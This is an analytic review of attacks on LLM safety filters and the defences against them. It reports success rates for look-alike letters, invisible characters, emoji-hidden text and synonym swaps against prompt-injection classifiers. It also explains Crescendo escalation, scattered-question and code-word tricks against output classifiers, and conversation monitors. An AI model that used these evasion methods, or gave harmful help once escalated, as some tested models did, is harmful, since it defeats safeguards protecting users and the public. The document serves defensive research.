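Meta's and Vijil's classifiers caught nearly every attack in plain text but missed most of them once the text was altered. Protect AI v1 missed a similar share of altered injections, but it had already missed 62% of injections in plain text. Microsoft's Prompt Shield is in between. It missed 72% of altered injections, and its miss rate in plain text was already more than half that. For jailbreaks, the alterations account for most of its misses.

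Hiding the text in invisible characters attached to an emoji got past every system every time. The other eleven disguises got past Protect AI v2 about 13% of the time on average, slightly less than the 16% of plain injections that it missed. The plain figures seem to come from a somewhat larger set of prompts, so a difference this small means little, but the eleven disguises clearly gave an attacker almost no advantage on average against this system.

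A small classifier can resist most character changes. Protect AI's later version did so without being any larger than the earlier one, released five months before. Both were built on the same base model, with 184 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a comparison of ten guardrails, also found two families of classifiers in which the smaller version did better than the larger one. Training therefore explains a good deal of the gap, and a developer can improve it at little extra running cost.

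### How look-alike letters compared with other changes

Look-alike letters did moderately well. Like accents, invisible spaces, underlining and extra-wide letters, they had average success rates between 44% and 76%. Replacing letters with numbers worked better, at 81% for injections and 95% for jailbreaks. Randomly deleting characters worked worst, at 27% for injections and 8% for jailbreaks.

The researchers also tried eight automated methods that mostly change words instead of characters, such as by swapping in synonyms. The attack program estimates which words most influence the classifier's verdict, then changes those. These methods succeeded less often overall, but different systems failed. Word changes got only 15% of injections past Vijil's classifier and 3% past Meta's, both of which character changes had easily defeated. They got 68% past Protect AI v2, which had resisted character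 changes. A developer who tests only one kind of disguise can therefore badly misjudge how robust a classifier is.

Openly available classifiers can also help an attacker against closed ones. Microsoft's Prompt Shield returned only a verdict, but Protect AI v2 also gave confidence scores, which show how much each word matters. When the researchers used those scores to choose which words to alter, seven of the eight methods got more injections past Prompt Shield, by up to about ten percentage points.

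All of these figures measure whether an attack passes the classifier, not how often the model behind it, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then did what the attacker wanted. Hackett and colleagues did some checks of whether altered prompts still worked, but they say that more rigorous measurements are needed. This is a particular problem for the most successful changes, such as hiding text in an emoji, because the hidden text is useless to an attacker if the model can't read it either.

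### Open models without a classifier

The second large test of 2025, *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025), sent altered requests directly to seven models that anyone can download. No separate classifier screened the requests, so any protection had to come from the models' own refusal training. The test used ten harmful requests and 15 kinds of change, with up to five variants of each combination, for more than 2,800 attempts.

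| Model | Success with look-alike characters | Average over all kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 86% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 80% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 42% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 26% | 40% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 10% | 18.5% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Size again predicts little, since the 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 did far better than the 14B and 32B versions. Look-alike characters were again in the middle, succeeding 56% of the time on average across the seven models. That is about the same as invisible and other control characters and somewhat less than encodings, which turn the whole request into a code.

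The DeepSeek models write out their reasoning before they answer. For encoded requests, this reasoning often showed them decoding the text correctly, recognizing that it was harmful, starting to comply and then correcting themselves. Some of the reasoning contained partial help even when the final answer looked safe, so products that show the reasoning to users could reveal that help.

There are good reasons to doubt these high rates. The results do not include a success rate for the same ten requests in plain letters. If Mistral 7B would have answered most of them anyway, the look-alikes achieved little. Sarabamoun also scored the answers mainly with automated rules, such as keyword searches, and checked only unclear cases by hand. Such rules can easily count a confused, irrelevant answer as a success. The narrow error margins do not resolve these doubts, because they come from resampling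 many attempts based on the same ten requests.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports much lower success rates for other small open models. It tests two codes and the removal of all vowels on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the average success rate was 1.3%. Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, succeeded 0.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% in Sarabamoun's test. The models and requests were different, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Removing vowels worked best, at 3.5%, perhaps because small models can read text without vowels more easily than text in code.

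### Repairs by the companies and newer tests

Hackett and colleagues first reported their methods to the companies in February 2024 and finished informing them in April 2025, when all the companies agreed to publication. According to Mindgard's published timeline, it reported the weakness in Microsoft's text moderation in March 2024 and the one in Prompt Shield in June. Microsoft rated the issue as moderately severe and had strengthened its protections by October. The 2025 study gives no date for its Prompt Shield tests, so its figures may describe the service before or after that change. Microsoft's documentation now lists "encoding attacks", including those that transform characters, among the attacks Prompt Shield is meant to catch.

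Meta replaced its classifier. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's description of the new version, mentions a modified tokeniser that resists inserted spaces and words broken into fragments, but it does not mention look-alike letters. On Meta's private set of jailbreaks, with the threshold set to block 1% of harmless prompts, the new version caught 97.5% of attacks, compared with 21.2% for the old one. Meta attributes this mainly to a change in how it trained the classifier, which has the same number of parameters as before. The company warns that attackers may still develop methods specifically to get around it.

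Checking whether such repairs last requires running the same test on each new version. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) provides a fixed set of prompts for this purpose, with disguises that include look-alike letters, number substitutions and invisible characters. Shire and Kim used it to test seven detectors, including Protect AI v2 and Prompt Guard 2, and also measured false positives, which Hackett and colleagues did not. One detector that did almost perfectly on ordinary test data blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so a real service would block a smaller share.

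Simple disguises alone now seem to achieve little against the strongest models, as the Italian test of ready-made templates showed, but changes of context still have large effects on some current classifiers. Li, Huang and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests that asked only for an explanation, for a teaching slide, of why someone might make them. GPT-6 Astra then let through 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, compared with 9% for JEV. However, JEV also flagged 27% of harmless requests, more than any of the language-model judges. Letting such a message through is not always a mistake, because explaining why people ask for something dangerous can be harmless. Look-alike letters, by contrast, don't change the meaning of a request, so a developer can try to restore the usual spelling before the text reaches the classifier.

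## Cleaning the text before the filter reads it

The obvious fix for look-alike letters is to replace them with the letters they imitate before the request reaches the classifier. This is a kind of normalisation, which means rewriting text into a standard form. A few lines of code can do it, with no retraining and almost no delay. However, the usual kind of normalisation leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged, and the kind that converts them can garble genuine Cyrillic text.

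### Why the standard method misses Cyrillic letters

Unicode often has more than one way to write a character. A program can store Ç as a single code point or as a C followed by a separate cedilla, and the two should look identical. Other variants look different, such as superscript ⁵ and ordinary 5, or the joined letters ﬁ and the separate letters f and i. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms that remove such differences. NFKC, the form most relevant to security, removes both kinds of difference. It breaks each character into its simplest equivalents, puts any accents in a fixed order, then rejoins letters and accents where a combined character exists.

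NFKC would undo some of the disguises in the test of six guardrails, such as extra-wide letters. But it leaves a Cyrillic а alone, because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin a, not a variant of it. Moe and Roald (2026) point out in *Stringalign*, a paper on software for comparing texts, that no Unicode normalisation form gives such look-alikes the same code point. This is sensible, because a form that merged them would change letters in nearly every Russian text.

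NFKC leaves Cyrillic look-alikes unchanged, but it can still change what a text means. For example, it turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Its *Normalization* FAQ recommends NFKC for identifiers such as user names and a milder form, NFC, for general text.

### The table of confusable characters

Unicode has a separate tool for look-alikes from different alphabets. Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), includes a table that maps each confusable character to a "prototype". The prototype of the Cyrillic с (U+0441) is the Latin c (U+0063). To compare two pieces of text, a program separates letters from their accents, removes invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with its prototype. The result is called a skeleton, and two texts are confusable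 if their skeletons match. The word "apple" in Latin letters has the same skeleton as the version spelled with a Cyrillic а.

A website can compare skeletons to stop someone from registering a user name that looks like an existing one. Nobody sees the skeletons, so they don't have to be readable. The prototype of the digit 1 is a lowercase l, for example, so "1 egg" becomes "l egg". The software developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts about 6,565 characters in the table and stresses that it is meant for detection, not normalisation. The table and NFKC convert 31 characters differently, so the cleaned text can also depend on which of them a program applies first.

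A developer who uses the table to clean text for a safety classifier is using it for something it was not made for. The classifier's result depends on the meaning of the converted text, so every odd replacement could affect it.

### Tests on detectors of AI-written text

Three studies from October 2026 measured how well cleaning works for programs that detect AI-written text. These programs are not safety filters, so applying the results to safety filters is an inference.

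The inference is reasonable for the basic weakness, because both kinds of system split text into tokens and learn mainly from normal spelling. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained detectors on three different base models and found that all three tokenisers broke words with look-alike letters into unusual pieces. They found the same weakness in a detector of a very different design. The inference is weaker for the side effects of cleaning. A detector of AI-written text responds to style and to how predictable the wording is, whereas a safety classifier responds to the subject, so a wrongly converted letter could affect one more than the other.

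Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, compared NFKC with confusable mapping. They replaced about 60 letters in each machine-written text with look-alikes, and 41% of the texts then evaded the detector. NFKC left that rate at 41%, while mapping common confusables to Latin letters reduced it to 2%. An attacker could also change fewer letters, since replacing about 15 per text let 13% through.

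The comparison is convincing within its limits, but the detector was poor. At its default setting, it labelled 76% of formal human texts as machine-written. Creanga and Dinu also tested the mapping only on altered texts, so their result does not show how the mapping affects ordinary writing.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) compared two tables on nine detectors, using two collections of English documents, RAID and DetectRL. The first table was the part of Unicode's table that maps characters to basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, with 1,861 entries. The second was a hand-picked table of 47 entries, nearly all Cyrillic and Greek letters.

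| Collection | Table | Swapped characters restored | Clean documents changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 entries | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | 1,861 entries | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 entries | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | 1,861 entries | 98.0% | 2.0% |

On RAID, the full table changed more than five times as many clean documents as the small one but restored hardly any more of the swapped characters. Four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more clean human texts than before when the full table was used, and none did with the small table. The full table also didn't make the detectors better at catching disguised text, partly because it merges many characters into one. For example, it turns a look-alike of the capital I into a lowercase l, so the word is still misspelt after the repair.

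The small table did so well on RAID because it covers the characters that RAID's attack uses. It missed more than a third of the characters in DetectRL's attack, which uses a different set. Shill and Nandi recommend matching the table to the attacks a developer expects, which is sensible for a known attack. But an attacker who learns which characters the table covers can use others. The developer can add those to the table, but each addition brings it closer to the large table and its side effects.

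Cleaning can also help innocent users. Invisible characters sometimes get into ordinary writing through formatting. When Shill and Nandi inserted them into human texts, one detector flagged 98% of those texts as machine-written. Once they removed the characters, it flagged 1%, the false-positive rate they had set. A safety classifier that is more likely to flag text with invisible characters might make similar mistakes, and removing the characters first would prevent that.

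### What cleaning does to Russian

All three studies used only English, so their figures leave out the people whom confusable mapping affects most. Take the Russian word "сор", which means litter and sounds roughly like "sor". It consists of three Cyrillic letters, and each has a Latin twin:

| Letter in the Russian word | Cyrillic code point | Letter after mapping | Latin code point |
|---|---|---|---|
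| с | U+0441 | c | U+0063 |
| о | U+043E | o | U+006F |
| р | U+0440 | p | U+0070 |

The mapping turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop", so a Russian question about sweeping litter out of a yard appears to mention a police officer. The small table causes this error too, because it contains all three letters.

Few Russian words turn into English ones, but many end up half converted. In lowercase "мусор", another word for rubbish, the small table leaves "м" alone and changes the other four letters to Latin. The result is "мycop", a mixture of alphabets that looks just like an attack. A classifier trained on normally spelled Russian may not recognise such words. It could then block harmless Russian requests and miss harmful ones, so cleaning could weaken the filter for a whole language. No one in the October studies measured the size of this effect. Mady and colleagues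 say it is an open question whether their cleaning method works for other scripts.

Other cleaning steps cause trouble in other languages. Programs often delete invisible characters, but some languages need them. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names of" without it. Mady and colleagues' method also strips accents, which turns "résumé" into "resume".

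A service can limit the damage by cleaning only the copy that the classifier reads and sending the original to the main model, which then answers the question the user actually asked. The classifier can still be wrong, though, and keeping the original intact doesn't help a user whose request it blocks.

### Gentler options

Developers can avoid some of this harm by cleaning the text more selectively or by training the classifier to handle altered text, but both approaches have drawbacks.

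#### Cleaning only words that mix alphabets

A program can look up which scripts each character in a word belongs to and check whether all the characters share one. If they don't, the word is mixed and the program cleans it. "Apple" with a Cyrillic а is mixed. The program leaves "сор" unchanged because all its letters are Cyrillic. The Unicode Consortium's rules allow for languages such as Japanese, which normally combines several scripts, and ignore digits and punctuation that many scripts share.

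An attacker can get around this method by writing some English words entirely in Cyrillic letters. The standard's example is "ѕсоре", which looks like "scope" but passes the test because it uses only one script. A program could search for such words too, but it would flag many legitimate words because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike.

The surrounding text can help a filter decide which words to clean. For web addresses, the Unicode Consortium suggests that a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is fine before the Russian ending .рф but suspicious before .com. A filter could similarly clean a Cyrillic word only when the sentence around it is in English. That would leave most Russian users' text unchanged, but it would still alter the word when someone asks in English what "сор" means.

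Some harmless expressions also mix alphabets. In physics, ρV, written with a Greek rho and a Latin V, means density times volume. The small table turns the rho into a p, which changes the meaning to pressure times volume.

#### Giving the classifier both copies

The classifier could compare the original text with the cleaned text. Shill and Nandi mention a detector by Sai Teja and colleagues (2025) that works along these lines, passing the difference between the two versions to a classifier. This preserves information that cleaning destroys. If cleaning changes a request in English a lot, that is evidence of a disguise.

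Reading two copies takes up to twice as much computation. The service also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The simplest rule is to block a request if either copy looks harmful, but this combines the false positives of both. If each copy alone led the classifier to block 0.05% of harmless requests, the rule would block between 0.05% and 0.1% of them, depending on how much the mistakes overlapped. Russian speakers would gain little from this rule, because the cleaned copy would still contain "cop". A classifier trained on both copies could learn when to ignore the cleaned one if its training data included plenty of ordinary Russian. Otherwise it might learn to treat any large difference between the copies as an attack, and Russian text always differs from its cleaned version.

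#### Training on altered text

A developer can train the classifier on examples with look-alike letters instead of cleaning the text. Mady and colleagues tested this separately from cleaning, with a threshold that flagged 1% of human-written texts. The table shows how much AI-written text their detector caught.

| Training text | Text in use | Caught, with look-alike letters | Caught, whole test |
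|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 11% | 79.5% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 86% | 93.8% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | not reported separately | 94.5% |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 97% | 96.6% |

Training the detector on altered text gave most of the protection without any cleaning, and cleaning the input during use added 11 percentage points. The worst result came from training the detector on cleaned text and then running it on uncleaned text.

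Cleaning the training data does harm because it removes examples the detector needs. The RAID collection contains each document in its original form and in several altered versions. Cleaning a version with look-alike letters makes it identical to the original, so the usual removal of duplicates then deletes it. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct texts remained after cleaning, a loss of 35%. A developer who prepares training data carefully can therefore weaken a detector without noticing, especially if a later version of the service drops the cleaning step.

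The difference between the last two rows is too small to prove much. When Mady and colleagues trained one setup three times with different random starting values, its results on this measure varied by nearly 11 points. The comparisons between cleaned and uncleaned text when the detector is in use are more reliable because they use the same trained detector.

Training on altered text doesn't damage Russian text, but more of it doesn't always help. With roughly six times as many altered examples from RAID, the detector got slightly better at recognizing a known set of disguises, catching 0.55 points more on RAID's test, but worse at ordinary detection, catching 3.4 points less on a different collection.

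### Disguises that no table can undo

Cleaning works on look-alike letters because a program can look up the normal letter for each one. Many other disguises can't be reversed with a fixed lookup. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in machine-written documents with synonyms, the share that one leading detector caught fell from 74% to 30%. Cleaning made no difference, since every letter was already normal. In tests by Mady and colleagues, cleaning helped noticeably against only two of twelve kinds of alteration, look-alike letters and invisible characters.

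An attacker can also invent a code for a single message and tell the main model how to read it. A table prepared in advance won't contain that code, so the classifier would have to follow the instructions and decode the text itself, which a small classifier may not be able to do.

### A theorem about small filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it guards leaves a gap that better training cannot close. The group, which includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, released a first version in July 2025 as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

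The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. Such a puzzle hides a message so that its maker can lock it quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computation to open it. The classic version uses a number n that is the product of two secret primes p and q, a starting number r and a number of steps t. The key to the message is:

r^(2^t) mod n

To find it, a computer squares r, keeps only the remainder after division by n, and repeats this on each result until it has done t squarings. Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip steps without knowing p and q, and that using more computers at once does not help. The maker knows p and q, and can shorten the calculation by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

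In a toy example with p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, n is 33 and the repeated squaring gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The maker instead divides 2⁵ = 32 by 2 × 10 = 20 and keeps the remainder, 12. Dividing 2¹² = 4,096 by 33 then leaves the same answer, 4. In a real puzzle, the primes are enormous and t is large enough to make the repeated squaring slow.

The proof works by hiding a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, and hiding the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle and solve it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't, and can't even tell the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a method of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the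 harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter has no access to the model's weights, and the result holds only if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers think.

The theorem shows that a vulnerable model exists, which is much weaker than showing that every model is vulnerable. The model in the proof has a special mode in which it looks for hidden puzzles and opens them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem contrived, but argue that one such model is enough because an outside filter should work whatever model it guards. That is a fair standard for a regulator who has to rely on filters for models that outsiders cannot inspect. But a company's filter only has to protect the company's own model, and the theorem does not show that this model would open such a puzzle. The headline of Quanta Magazine's article on this research, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections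 Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore overstates the result.

A service can also use defences that this theorem does not cover. A classifier can check the answer, which may be in plain language even if the request was not. Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem about filters on answers, but it applies where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, and they note that filtering is easy where the harm is obvious. The first theorem also does not cover activation probes, because they use the model's internal state.

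Unlike a time-lock puzzle, look-alike letters are quick to undo, since converting them back to ordinary letters takes one table lookup per character. The theorem is therefore not a reason to skip this step.

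## Small steps within one conversation, and filters that read the whole exchange

In escalation, a user moves towards forbidden content within one conversation, with each message asking for only slightly more than the one before. Cleaning the text does nothing to stop this, because every message can be in ordinary letters.

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has instructions not to give away the ending of a detective novel. If a customer asks who the murderer is, it refuses. Another customer asks what the novel is about, then which characters have a secret, then which of those secrets matters most in the last chapters. Finally, this customer asks the chatbot to turn its last answer into a short summary with names. That request mentions neither a murderer nor an ending, and the revealing part is in the chatbot's own earlier answer, so a filter that reads only the request would let it through.

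### The Crescendo attack

The best-known version of escalation is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker opens with a general question about the subject and then keeps referring back to the model's replies. The researchers compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

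To see why the attack works, the researchers used it on a mild task, getting Meta's Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They asked for a short history of swearing in English, then for a history of one particular word, then for a paragraph using "it". The model tended to begin refusals with "I" and agreements with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of those two words to estimate how likely it was to comply.

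| Messages sent | Estimated chance of compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| Both histories, paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| Both histories, paragraph using the word, which the attacker names | under 1% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the attacker named the word. Both requests mean the same thing, so the model's refusals depended heavily on the wording of the latest message. The model was also generally more likely to comply as the researchers put more sentences of its previous answer back into the conversation, and that likelihood still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence.

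The researchers then automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages. When the target refused, the program deleted the refused message from the conversation and tried a different one, up to ten times. They ran the attack ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks. It succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Google's Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten runs succeeded for 98% of the tasks against GPT-4 and for all of them against Gemini Pro. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and the researchers checked only the highest-scoring ones by hand.

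In their manual tests on Google's Gemini service, the underlying model complied in two of ten tasks but a filter on its output was triggered, an early sign that such filters could help. An escalating conversation often ends in a plainly harmful answer, which a filter can catch even if none of the user's messages are plainly harmful.

### Results on newer models

An escalating attack's measured success depends heavily on the test. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Crescendo and four other multi-message attacks on a standard set of 159 harmful requests. Some attacks lost much of their advantage when all had the same limits on turns and retries. A reported success rate therefore partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do.

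The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the attacks, so success rates from different studies are hard to compare. But the attacks have improved since 2024. Zhang and colleagues combined the best parts of Crescendo and a newer method, and the combined attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models.

*ADVERSA* (2026) tested three newer models, but with only five conversations each. Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful help in two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. In three of these four conversations, the model complied with the attacker's opening message, before any escalation. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied after the attacker reframed the request.

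None of these tests included Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested attacks on Fable 5 that rewrote single prompts instead of building up a conversation, so those success rates don't measure escalation.

*SoK* (2026), a survey with controlled tests, found that a jailbreak's success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the steps than on the length of the conversation or the number of queries.

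### What happens inside the model

Defences that work on single prompts can fail against escalation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a Llama model trained with "circuit breakers", a method that disrupts the model's activations when they resemble those that lead to harmful text. Crescendo still got past this defence, which in earlier tests had reduced the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8%.

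*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that the way a model's activations represent harm shifts during a conversation and often doesn't match the representation researchers find with single prompts. Harmful content also becomes easier to distinguish from harmless content in the activations as the conversation continues. Attack success correlated with changes in a partly separate representation related to refusal. A model may therefore stop refusing while still representing the conversation as harmful.

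If so, an activation probe could detect the harm even after refusal training has failed. But a developer would have to train the probe on whole conversations, because one trained on single prompts could learn the wrong pattern.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's original defence used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Their methods included gradual escalation, decomposition, role-play and encodings. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

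One reported jailbreak had seemed to succeed, but only because an ordinary software bug let the service keep sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

This first prototype was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, built to block chemical weapons content, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing were done on the prototype, so they do not show how well the improved version would have resisted jailbreaks. Anthropic later said that participants in a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

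Another weakness of the design was that the output classifier could not see the questions. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. An attacker can scatter pieces of a question through a long harmless text, such as a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble them. The input classifier may miss the scattered question, and the model can disguise its answer to get past the output classifier. An attacker can also agree on code words with the model. For example, if a user tells the model to call flour "sand" and the oven "the garage", its bread recipe will include an instruction to leave wet sand in the garage for 40 minutes, which makes sense only to someone who has read the earlier message.

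Such disguises make the model less capable. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks that combined scattered questions with disguised answers, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

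### Reading the answer with the conversation

Anthropic's solution was the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In the bookshop example, it would read both the request for a summary with names and the earlier answers the summary draws on.

The first exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer. Anthropic then brought computing well below the old pair's level by putting a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, an activation probe scores each answer as the model writes it, averaging over recent tokens so that a single odd word is unlikely to set it off. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The service combines both scores, giving the probe slightly more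 weight. The combination works better than either alone, partly because the probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems Anthropic tested. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary queries refused |
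|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, if the old pair of filters used about as much as the 2025 version, which added 23.7%. An increase that small makes it practical to run the system on all traffic.

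The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than the rates suggest because testers found so few. They found one high-risk jailbreak against the final system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work. The old system's rate would have produced about four, so the difference could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, although Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

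None of the bounty hunters found a universal jailbreak of the final system. But experts outside the bounty program found some for the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% probably came from better training and thresholds, not from reading the whole exchange, because the table also shows that Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of ordinary queries. The final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

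Cunningham and colleagues do not give a separate success rate for escalation. Their results show that the system resists a mixture of attacks by motivated people, so it probably also helps when an escalating conversation ends in a harmful answer.

### When no single answer is harmful

A user can also collect enough information for a harmful purpose without any single answer looking harmful. The bookshop's customer might ask five questions about alibis and work out who the murderer is from the answers, even though none of them identifies the killer. To prevent this, a monitor has to judge what the user has learned so far.

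Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed an early attempt, the Sequential Monitor, in 2025. After each turn, a language model reads all the user's messages so far and judges whether together they point to something harmful. The monitor does not read the answers. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a serious limitation, because the same questions can lead to vague, harmless answers or to detailed instructions.

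Their own system, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the draft of the next answer, then decides whether the user may see it. It tries to find the exact turn at which the user would have enough information. Let S(t) be 1 if the conversation, including the draft answer at turn t, contains enough for a capable person to carry out the harmful goal, and 0 if it does not. The critical turn t* is then:

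t* = the smallest t for which S(t) = 1

Blocking after t* is too late, but blocking earlier may interrupt someone with a harmless purpose. In a harmless conversation, S(t) is always 0, so any block is a false positive.

Shen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor to make this decision. They used 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, in which an AI agent played the user. The harmless conversations used similar technical terms, so the monitor could not succeed just by spotting suspicious words. Training rewarded the monitor for blocking at the critical turn and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

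The table shows how several monitors did on conversations outside TurnGate's training data. A harmful conversation counts as missed if the monitor did not block it by the critical turn.

| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | Conversation and draft answer | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained only on labels for whole conversations | Conversation and draft answer | 8.9% | 39.1% |
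| Sequential Monitor with GPT-5.2 | User's messages | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Sequential Monitor with Qwen3-4B | User's messages | 83.1% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.2 without special training | Conversation and draft answer | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, a standard safety classifier | Conversation and draft answer | 99.8% | 0.2% |

TurnGate did better than the Sequential Monitor with GPT-5.2 on both measures, even though it uses a much smaller model. Its training seems to matter more than its access to the full conversation. Access alone does not explain the result, since GPT-5.2 missed far more harmful conversations when it read everything than when it read only the user's messages, and Llama Guard missed nearly all of them. Shen and colleagues did not train a version of TurnGate that reads only the user's messages, so their results do not show how much reading the answers helps.

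For picture stories, a filter may need to read only the user's side of the exchange. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studied users who build a hateful story from images that each look innocent. A monitor that read all the user's inputs before each new image caught most of these stories, with very few false positives. This result is plausible because the user's instructions largely determine the story, whereas someone who asks a technical question depends on the model for the content.

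TurnGate wrongly blocked about one in six harmless conversations. The researchers had deliberately made these resemble the harmful ones, so the rate would be much lower for ordinary traffic. Chemists and security professionals may still be blocked more often than other users, because their everyday questions resemble the test conversations. TurnGate also stopped 40.9% of harmful conversations before the critical turn, about as many as it stopped exactly on time. Stopping early does no harm when the user is an attacker, but it shows that TurnGate often blocks a conversation before the user has enough information to do damage.

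### New subjects and persistent attackers

TurnGate missed more than twice as many harmful conversations on subjects it was not trained on, though Shen and colleagues call the loss of performance moderate. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of those about chemistry, compared with 11.8% for the version trained on chemistry.

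The versions trained and tested on one subject also had lower false positive rates than the combined monitor, at 2.6% for chemistry and 7.1% for cybersecurity. A company might therefore do better with a separate monitor for each subject, though it would need a reliable way to choose between them.

Shen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which an AI attacker could learn from its failures by going back after a block and trying another route. It succeeded on 26% of the harmful goals with one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% with five rounds. TurnGate still did better than the other defences they tested, but a block achieves little if the attacker can return to an earlier point in the conversation, as Crescendo did in 2024. A service could make this harder by counting blocked attempts against the user's account, even if the user deletes them from the chat.

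### The cost of long conversations

A monitor that judges every turn has more chances to make a mistake in a long conversation. If it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless turns and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. Real mistakes are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a user who spends an afternoon on one project is still more likely to be interrupted than someone who asks a single question.

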